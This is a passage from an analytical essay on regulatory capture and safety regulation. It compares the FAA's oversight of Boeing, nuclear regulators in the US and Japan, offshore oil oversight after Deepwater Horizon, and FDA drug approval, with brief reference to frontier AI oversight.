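The career of Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety at the time of the crashes, shows how close the agency and the industry were. In 2012, as an FAA manager, he co-chaired a committee on certification with a Boeing employee, and its recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation. He then worked for the aerospace industry's trade association before returning to the FAA in 2017. This does not show that the industry job affected any decision. In December 2019 Bahrami told the House committee's staff that he was unfamiliar with the details of the estimate of 15 crashes, which suggests poor communication inside the FAA as much as loyalty to Boeing.

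The approval of MCAS looks more like a failure of competence. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Officials can hardly have ignored a danger to favour Boeing if they didn't know about it. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing toy guns to a knife fight. The international panel counted 24 engineers in the office overseeing Boeing, only six of them senior.

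Ignorance is a weaker excuse for leaving the MAX in service after December 2018, because by then the FAA had its own estimate of the danger and Boeing had admitted that it had not reassessed MCAS after the redesign. Officials may have deferred to Boeing or sincerely believed that pilots could now handle the fault. By Carpenter's standard, the disputes over rudder cables and lightning come closer to capture than the approval of MCAS does, but proving capture there would still require showing that the specialists were right.

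The two explanations can also be connected. If manufacturers pressed for more delegation, and delegation gave FAA engineers less chance to learn how new systems worked, then industry influence helped cause the lack of expertise.

### Reform and the door plug

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose information about safety-critical systems like MCAS, and they face fines if they interfere with employees who act for the FAA. The FAA must approve those employees individually. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of certain critical features.

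Two months later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General still doubted that the FAA could identify the next serious danger at Boeing through its oversight. The office made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at almost 15,000 feet. Nobody died. Boeing's workers had removed the panel in the factory and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it in place. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its workers properly. It also criticised the FAA, whose audits had not made Boeing correct repeated problems with how it removed parts and recorded the work. The 2020 law was mainly about approving designs, so it is not surprising that it didn't prevent a mistake on the production line.

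The FAA capped production of the MAX at 38 planes a month and sent more inspectors to the factories. In September 2025 it proposed fines of $3.1 million, alleging among other things that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorized representative to sign off a MAX that did not meet the rules so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Representatives had reported such pressure in 2016, and it evidently persisted. The proposed fines were small for a company of Boeing's size. A 2015 settlement that resolved 13 investigations initially cost Boeing $12 million, while the company made more than $80 billion in gross profit over the period when most of the violations occurred.

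Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 planes, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. It had withdrawn this delegated authority for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In October, the FAA raised the production cap to 42.

### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that all 67 people on the two aircraft died. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB named the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, and its failure to review the available data or act on recommendations.

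According to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026), a 2013 near miss in the same place led a working group to recommend that the FAA move or remove the route, but the agency declined. NTSB investigators also found thousands of earlier occasions when airliners and helicopters had come dangerously close to each other near the airport.

Capture by industry explains little of this, since the helicopter belonged to the Army and airlines had no obvious reason to want the route there. A shortage of controllers that night doesn't explain it either. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress, the board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), says that the tower was below its target staffing level but had enough people to give the helicopters their own controller. The supervisor left one controller to handle helicopters and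 airliners, and that controller recalled feeling "a little overwhelmed" shortly before the collision. Homendy also criticises the FAA's safety culture and its failure to share and analyse data.

In the MAX case, the FAA never received important facts. Before the midair collision that killed 67 people near Washington in 2025, it had the warning and years of data but did not move the helicopter route. An independent investigator could say so publicly, but only after the collision.

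### How much credit the regulator deserves

According to Barnett's study, quoted in Euronews' *Flying on a plane is safer now than ever before, study finds* (2024), passengers' risk of death in the countries with the weakest records "remains many times as high" as elsewhere. Airlines around the world fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so aircraft design probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Stricter regulators may explain some of it, but the safer countries also tend to be richer and can spend more on airports, maintenance and pilot training.

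The worldwide risk also fell in every period in the table, usually by about half, which doesn't look like the effect of any single law. Engines, navigation equipment and flight simulators all improved over the same years. Airlines and manufacturers also have their own reasons to prevent crashes, which are public and expensive. The MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, though the prospect of such a loss didn't stop it from selling a dangerous plane.

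The case for a public body is stronger where companies have little reason to help one another. United had no commercial reason to warn TWA about the mountain in Virginia, but a system that collects reports from every airline can pass on such a warning. It is hard to say how much of the 39-fold fall in risk came from sharing information this way, because many other improvements were made around the same time.

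## Nuclear power and offshore oil: agencies that also promoted the industry

Until 1996 the FAA had a legal duty to promote American aviation as well as regulate it. Congress removed the duty to promote it after a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Everglades and killed all 110 people on board. Governments often combine the two tasks when a technology is new, partly because the officials who want it to succeed are among the few who understand it. CAISI, which tests frontier AI, is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business.

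An official who must both promote an industry and regulate its safety faces more immediate pressure to promote it. If a nuclear plant has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, an official who runs the agency for four years has a 99.6 percent chance of leaving before one happens, while a delay in opening the plant will annoy a minister within the month.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

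In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both encourage the industry and keep it safe. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public "without imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". Avoiding excessive requirements is sensible, but because the AEC also wanted the plants built, it had a stake in which requirements counted as excessive.

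The AEC also had a reason to keep bad news quiet. In 1965 researchers working for the agency estimated that the worst imaginable reactor accident could kill 45,000 people. The AEC did not release their work until 1973. By then critics had spent a decade attacking its rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants. According to the NRC's account, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation should be separated. Supporters had something to gain from this, since a safety approval is more reassuring when it doesn't come from the product's promoter.

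In October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975. Promotion and research went to a separate body, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. This account comes from Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy.

In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped, and about half of one reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had warned the operators in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission found that some of the AEC's old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, even though promoting nuclear power was no longer part of its job.

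That explanation had become much less plausible by 2001. NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant to shut down by the end of that year so that inspectors could look for cracks, but the owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, but its inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

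### Fukushima

Japan had not separated regulating nuclear power from promoting it when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. The earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity. The tsunami then flooded the ground around the reactor buildings to a depth of about four metres and disabled most of the backup generators. Operators could not cool the fuel, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

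*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) presents the findings of an inquiry that Japan's parliament created and that did not answer to the ministries. It draws on interviews with 1,167 people. The Fukushima plant's safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power.

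NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk but gave the company no specific instructions. It also kept no records of its discussions about the plant's tsunami defences, so outsiders could not find out what was said.

NISA had told operators to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines by June 2009. TEPCO learned that many parts needed strengthening and moved its own deadline to January 2016. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had strengthened nothing at the three reactors that melted down. The delay is damning evidence against the regulator, though the lack of strengthening may not have contributed to the accident. The Diet's investigators suspected that the shaking had damaged one reactor before the tsunami arrived,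 but the International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 2015 that it found no sign of such damage to the main safety systems.

NISA told the operators that they did not need to plan for a long power failure, then asked them to write a report explaining why not. The investigators got proof of this only by using the Diet's legal power to demand documents, after NISA had failed to answer several requests.

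The National Diet of Japan's commission called the result "regulatory capture" and blamed NISA's lack of expertise. By Carpenter's standard, the case against NISA is stronger than the one against the FAA over MCAS, because the regulator knew about the danger and the industry's motive and actions are on record. TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt operations at its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it used the power companies' federation to drag out negotiations. In 2010, when regulators leaned toward requiring precautions against severe accidents, the companies lobbied to slow them down.

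However, some of the findings point to the ministry rather than the company. The commission also criticised TEPCO for obeying METI and relying on it. A safety agency inside a ministry that wants reactors to run may be lenient without any company persuading it. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, that leniency would not be capture.

The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed it more broadly on obedience and a reluctance to question authority. But the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake's centre, shut down safely. Its owner had the same regulator and national culture as TEPCO, but had built the plant on higher ground. Culture and weak regulation may have made the disaster possible, but TEPCO could still have acted on the warnings.

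In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is attached to the environment ministry and whose five commissioners need the Diet's consent. The new body made precautions against severe accidents compulsory and required existing reactors to meet its standards before restarting. In 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because an active fault might run under the reactor at Tsuruga, a decision NISA probably would not have made. But METI, which promotes nuclear power, regained some influence in 2023, when a new law gave it the main say over how long reactors may operate. One of the five commissioners voted against the change.

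### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, had a financial reason to favour the oil industry. From 1982 it leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars in payments from them and enforced safety on their rigs. On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped.

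The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, appointed by President Barack Obama, reported in January 2011 that the immediate causes were mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It listed nine decisions that made the blowout more likely, seven of which saved time. The MMS had approved one of them, a plan to place a cement plug unusually deep in the well.

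The commission found that behind these mistakes was a regulator that lacked money, expertise and a clear idea of its job. The MMS's budget had stayed flat or fallen for twenty years while deepwater production boomed. The law required the agency to develop oil quickly and to protect people and the sea, with little guidance on how to balance the two. According to the full report, quoted in Safety and Health Magazine's *Blame to go around*, the agency had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said in ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* that this had led to "revenue trumping safety".

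But the agency did sometimes try to be stricter. Under several presidents, the MMS proposed requiring companies to run a documented system for managing safety risks, but gave way each time to industry opposition until after the disaster. It also tried to make companies report more accidents and warning signs. The industry objected to the cost, and the MMS dropped the plan after the White House budget office sided with the industry. American companies therefore had no legal duty to report uncontrolled leaks of oil and gas or near misses, although aviation had been collecting near-miss reports since the 1970s. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate, so companies were probably not reporting many injuries.

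Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, doubts that the mixture of tasks explains much. The staff who collected the money worked in Colorado, while those who oversaw drilling worked mostly in Louisiana. The two groups cooperated so badly that Congress had considered bringing them closer together. Many people later connected the disaster with a scandal over gifts and sex with oil company contacts, but that scandal involved the Colorado staff.

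Carrigan puts more weight on what voters and politicians wanted. From 1996 to 2009, only one congressional hearing at which the MMS testified dealt substantially with regulation, while 34 topics on its hearing lists concerned finding oil or leasing land. In 1990 Americans preferred protecting the environment to economic growth by almost four to one, but by early 2010 growth was ahead by 15 percentage points. An agency that favours drilling because the public and both parties want more of it looks more responsive than captured. But no pollster asked Americans whether oil companies should have to report near misses. Industry opposition to specific safety rules fits the definition of capture better than the general enthusiasm for oil does.

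A month after the blowout, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would split the MMS into three bodies, one each for revenue, leasing and safety. The commission wanted to go further and create an independent safety agency within the department, funded by industry fees and run for a fixed term by an engineer or other technical expert, but Congress did not create it.

The split changed less than its publicity suggested. Carrigan recounts that the leasing and safety bureaus continued to share a computer system and a New Orleans office, and one official said that staff could still "walk down the hall" to resolve problems. The bureaus still had to coordinate, since a task force had found 49 ways in which each one's work depended on the other's. New rules after the spill, such as compulsory safety management and stricter tests of blowout-prevention equipment, probably did more to change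 how the rigs operated.

### The charge that the NRC is too careful

A regulator that no longer promotes its industry may become too cautious, since blocking a useful product seldom hurts its reputation. President Trump accused the NRC of excessive caution in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order notes that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation.

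The comparison is weaker than it looks. The NRC was already in charge for the last four years of the productive period. As the order's wording implies, the NRC has also authorised reactors since 1978 that companies then chose not to build or abandoned during construction. Utilities cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive.

The two reactors that did open are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Their owners applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012, but did not finish building them until 2023 and 2024, at more than twice the expected cost. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent over $500 million preparing its design for the NRC, whose technical review took about three and a half years. This was a heavy burden for a young company, but its first project collapsed in 2023, after the NRC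 had approved the design, because the expected price of the electricity had risen too far.

Regulation could still be to blame if it makes construction itself expensive. In a 2020 study of American plants, Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and co-authors found that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" expenses, such as supervising workers. The cost of the building that contains a reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this. Critics of the NRC can fairly reply that supervision costs more when inspectors demand more paperwork, or when a new rule makes workers tear out finished pipes. In 2016 Jessica Lovering and co-authors found that building costs had fallen in South Korea while they rose steeply in the United States. South Korea regulates its reactors but has built the same designs repeatedly, so this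 comparison can't separate the effect of lighter regulation from the effect of practice.

The harm from having too little nuclear power depends on what people burn instead, regardless of how much of the shortfall regulation caused. Our World in Data estimates deaths from accidents and air pollution per unit of electricity, and its nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. The last column shows these estimates scaled to the yearly output of a large reactor, about 7.9 terawatt-hours.

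| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per reactor-year of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 194 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 22 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Solar | 0.02 | 0.2 |

On these figures, a year's extra review leads to about 190 deaths if it delays a reactor that would have replaced a coal plant, and none if the reactor would have replaced solar panels. The coal estimate comes from older European data, and plants with modern filters kill fewer people. Nuclear power's low death rate may be partly due to the strict rules that critics want to relax, so it doesn't show that looser rules would be just as safe.

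Japan closed its reactors after Fukushima, and electricity prices rose as it imported more fuel. Matthew Neidell and co-authors estimated that people used less heating as a result, and that more of them died from the cold than from the accident. The National Diet of Japan's investigators could not have weighed these deaths, because they had left energy policy out of their inquiry. An investigation into one accident will seldom count the people whom more caution would harm.

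### Putting the two tasks back together

Congress had already addressed part of the complaint in the ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate 88 to 2 in 2024 and requires the NRC to regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. Trump's order cites this law but goes further, stating that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power". A health department can avoid burdening restaurants needlessly without having to help more of them open. The order also sets a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050, which gives the NRC something close to the AEC's old double task.

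The president's order requires a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months and caps the hourly fees the NRC charges applicants, which he believes reward delay. A deadline could reduce real waste. But if engineers still have doubts when it arrives, the NRC must either refuse the licence or approve a design it doesn't fully understand. Refusing may be difficult for an agency whose mission includes facilitating nuclear power.

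Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the NRC, without giving a cause. The law appeared to forbid this at the time, though the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling has since removed most such protection. The remaining commissioners knew that they too could be dismissed if they resisted.

The new rules arrived in 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that may be the NRC's most consequential change to licensing in a generation. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that the planned changes extend to plants already running. In October the NRC completed the first major change, which lets companies support a licence application with results from demonstration reactors authorised by the Energy or War Department. The Energy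 Department inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, so the NRC will now rely partly on a promoter's evidence. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that applicants must still meet all the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial plant differs from the one tested.

In November the NRC narrowed the role of an independent expert committee that has advised on reactor safety since the AEC's time. The committee will concentrate on technologies that are, in the words of the president's order, "truly novel or noteworthy". Its chairman supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The narrower role may well keep experts from wasting time on familiar designs, but reactors with familiar designs can also become unsafe. The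 reactor at Davis-Besse had been running for more than twenty years when its lid was found to be corroded.

The most disputed proposal concerns radiation. American rules assume that even a tiny dose carries some risk, in proportion to its size, so plants must keep doses as low as they reasonably can, even below the legal limit. On a common estimate, 1,000 millisieverts, a very large dose, adds five percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. If risk is proportional to dose, one millisievert adds one in 20,000, or 50 deaths among a million people exposed. Nobody could detect those 50 among the hundreds of thousands in the group who would die of cancer anyway, so the assumption is very hard to test.

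Trump's order says the assumption that radiation risk is proportional to dose lacks a sound scientific basis, though the National Diet of Japan's commission had described it as the international consensus. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the principle has been in force for 50 years and is used around the world. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) attributes the change to the president's push. The NRC could be right to reconsider a costly assumption, but because the president had already announced the answer, the public has little reason to treat the agency's agreement as independent scientific judgment.

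The separation of leasing and safety in offshore oil has also ended. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order that reunites the two in one bureau and leaves revenue collection outside it. The order describes having two sets of managers and computer systems as wasteful and says that the stricter rules adopted after 2010 remain in force. It also says that reviews of the Deepwater Horizon disaster found its root causes mainly in the companies' mistakes and not in the organisation of the MMS. The National Commission did fault the companies, but it also called for fundamental reform of the regulator, which the order's account leaves out.

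*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators have warned the merger could weaken oversight. Senior Democrats have asked Congress's watchdog to look into it, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Rep. Jared Huffman's office, 2026). If Carrigan is right that the split changed little, undoing it may also change little. The clearest loss is a bureau chief whose main job was safety and who could object openly when the leasing bureau was rushing. Such disagreements will now take place inside one bureau, under a director who is also expected, under the order, to advance the administration's "energy dominance" agenda. The same director must report by July 2027 on how the bureau has expanded its safety inspections.

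## Medicines: the two errors of a regulator that can say no

Aviation and nuclear regulators approve so few new designs that researchers mostly study their mistakes one at a time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives 100 to 150 applications for new drugs a year and approves about 60 percent of them (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*). With that many decisions, researchers can look for patterns in the harmful drugs it let through and the useful ones it kept from patients.

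The FDA's main power is approval before sale, the power people most often propose for an agency overseeing frontier AI. A company must first test a new drug on people, typically for five to ten years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter these trials are never approved. The company then sends the FDA its results in an application that can exceed 100,000 pages. FDA reviewers decide whether the company may sell the drug, for which illness, at what dose and with what warnings. Insurers and doctors also rely on the FDA's evaluation, as the physician Ramachandran (2025) told the Senate, so approval helps sell a drug as well as making the sale legal.

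### The approval threshold

A regulator that can refuse products can make the error of wrongful approval, which is allowing a product that does net harm, or wrongful refusal, which is blocking or delaying one that does net good. The FDA could avoid every wrongful approval by refusing every drug, but patients would then die of treatable diseases.

Suppose a drug brings a benefit B if it works as hoped and a harm H if it turns out to be dangerous, and p is the chance that it is dangerous. Approving it gains (1−p)B − pH on average, while refusing it gains nothing. Approval is the better choice when

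p < B/(B+H)

If H is nine times B, the FDA should approve the drug whenever the chance of harm is below 10 percent.

Officials have a reason to be stricter than this, since the victims of a refusal seldom know that the drug could have saved them. If the public blames officials k times as much for harm they allowed as for benefit they prevented, the threshold they act on becomes B/(B+kH). If k is 5, the threshold falls from 10 percent to about 2.2 percent. Officials would then keep a drug with a 5 percent chance of harm off the market, even though approving it would produce an average net gain of half of B.

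An agency can ask for more evidence, so saying no is not always excessive caution. When the chance of harm is exactly 10 percent, approving the drug at once gains nothing on average. A trial that showed with certainty whether the drug was dangerous would let the FDA approve it in nine cases out of ten, for an average gain of 0.9B. The trial is worth waiting for unless patients would lose more than 0.9B from the delay.

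### Thalidomide

The FDA's most famous decision was a delay of this kind. The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States, and the FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. At the time, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a drug it did not consider safe. Kelsey repeatedly judged the application incomplete, so Merrell had to resubmit it and the 180 days began again.

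In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The 17 known American cases came partly from tablets that Merrell had given more than 1,000 doctors as an experiment.

Thalidomide is a strong argument for approval before sale, since no lawsuit could give the children their limbs back. But Kelsey did not know about the danger to unborn children when she began delaying approval. She wanted better evidence of safety, including about nerve damage in adults, and the same insistence must sometimes have delayed safe drugs. President John F. Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962 for blocking thalidomide, but officials are rarely honored for approving a good drug a year early.

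Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on expensive new drugs that did little good. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted on the hearings without thalidomide. The law Congress passed in 1962 required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over trials on people and removed the time limit on the agency's reviews. Control over trials addressed the problem of Merrell's tablets. The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which worked as a sedative and which the FDA had kept off the market under the old safety law.

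In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for a blood cancer, with strict rules to keep it away from pregnant women. The drug was still as dangerous to an unborn child, but someone with a deadly cancer has much more to gain from it than someone with nausea, and the rules greatly reduced the chance of harm.

### Drugs that came late or never

Peltzman tried to measure the 1962 law's net cost to patients. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Because the number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, Peltzman used the earlier years to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. He estimated that companies would have introduced about 41 a year after 1962 if the law had not changed. He then compared the value of the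 good drugs patients had lost with the money they no longer wasted on useless ones, and put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on everything they spent on drugs.

A comparison with Britain gives a rough check. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell found that the United States got 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. He called the delay in new medicines reaching Americans the "drug lag". He estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

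The fall in new drugs is clearer than the harm it did. Peltzman's forecast rests on only 15 years of data, and thalidomide might have made companies more cautious whatever the law required. His 1973 calculation also leaves out safety, so it doesn't count the injuries the law prevented. Kefauver was right that many drugs did little good. When the FDA reviewed pre-1962 products with help from the National Academy of Sciences, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. Many of these were probably new combinations of old ingredients, though, which Peltzman did not count as new drugs.

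Patients who lose out from a delay are sometimes visible. In October 1988, about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to AIDS drugs. They knew which drugs they wanted and that they would probably die without treatment. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company promises to complete further trials. The drug lag has since largely disappeared, and companies now usually apply to the FDA first.

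### One standard for different diseases

Whether the FDA is too strict may depend on the disease. The usual statistical standard for a drug trial allows a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the chance that would do patients the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, it was 23.9 to 27.8 percent, about ten times the usual standard. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent.

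An earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, gives results for 25 leading causes of early death. It scores the severity of each disease from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death, using American data on deaths and disability. The harm from side effects is always 0.07 on the same scale. The worse the disease, the more patients lose when the FDA rejects an effective drug, and the more useless drugs it is worth letting through to avoid that:

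| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The 2.5 percent standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for five.

These figures assume that half the drugs entering such a trial work. If only one in ten did, about 72 percent of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed a 27.9 percent standard would be useless, so the best standard would be stricter. Loosening the standard might also lower the share of tested drugs that work, because companies would have more reason to test weak ones. The FDA often wants two successful trials but sometimes accepts one, so 2.5 percent only roughly describes its practice. These objections affect the exact numbers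 more than the main point, which is that one standard for every disease will be too strict for some patients and too lax for others.

### Fees and deadlines

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications, and in return the FDA has promised to meet deadlines. It aims to decide on 90 percent of new drug applications within ten months. In 2008 these fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA planned to spend on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

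A company owes the fee even if the FDA refuses its drug, and it cannot take the application to a more lenient American agency. The FDA therefore has less reason to please any one company than the auditors in Gujarat had to please the factories that hired them. The industry as a whole has more influence, because the fee law expires every five years and the FDA negotiates its next commitments with the companies. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* reports that the current law expires on 30 September 2027 and that the FDA has published its proposed commitments for 2028 to 2032.

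Faster reviews have helped many patients. Congress's auditors found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and co-authors estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) asked whether the deadlines had also made reviews worse, and found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA pointed out errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline, 15 percent later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so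 a few disputed cases could change the result.

The argument continued for years. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions clustered before deadlines. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant after they cleaned the data and accounted for other differences between the drugs. Nardinelli had also written the FDA's response to the 2008 study.

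Regulators seem to rush even when nobody has given them a deadline. Cohen and colleagues found that 18.6 percent of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also bunched at month-ends and before national holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States and the Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reported side effects, including deaths, than other drugs for the same diseases.

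Cohen and colleagues think that regulators are rushing to finish pending applications. They suggest that the rush favours approval because the public can count approvals immediately, while side effects may take years to appear. The pattern appears in countries with quite different systems, so industry money explains little of it. The study doesn't measure the lives that the drugs saved, so it can't show whether the rush did more harm than good.

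### OxyContin and aducanumab

OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, looks more like a case of a company influencing one decision. The FDA approved it in December 1995 with a label that said its slow release "is believed to reduce the abuse liability". The maker, Purdue Pharma, had no clinical study showing this. People soon learned to crush the tablets and take the whole dose at once, while Purdue's sales staff told doctors that the drug was less addictive than other opioids.

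Curtis Wright, the FDA official who led the review, left the agency in 1997 and joined Purdue the next year. Federal prosecutors later wrote that Purdue employees had spent days in a room near Wright's office helping with the FDA's review. This case comes closer to Carpenter's standard of proof for capture than most do, because the claim lacked evidence, helped the company and came from a review the company had helped with. The evidence doesn't prove that anyone had promised Wright a job.

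Purdue pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction to OxyContin. Abby Alpert, William Evans and co-authors (2022) found that overdose deaths grew more slowly in five states where strict prescription rules had led Purdue to market the drug less.

Patients also pressed for approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed to be failing, then reanalysed the data and found signs of benefit in one of them. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers on the drug voted that the evidence did not show it worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, using the accelerated route that followed the AIDS protests. It relied on the drug's ability to clear a protein from the brain, a sign of benefit that Ramachandran calls unvalidated.

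Congressional investigators later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year. But the Alzheimer's Association, a patient group, had also campaigned for the drug, and the FDA had not approved a new kind of Alzheimer's treatment since 2003. Either pressure could have tipped the decision. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had no approval of its own to defend, like the NTSB in aviation. It then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

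### A reputation under pressure

The FDA has refused many powerful companies, although no law has ever stopped the president from firing its commissioner. Carpenter attributes much of this independence to the agency's reputation as a protector of patients, which the thalidomide case greatly strengthened. That reputation depended on expert staff and on leaders who let them judge the evidence, and both came under strain in 2025 and 2026.

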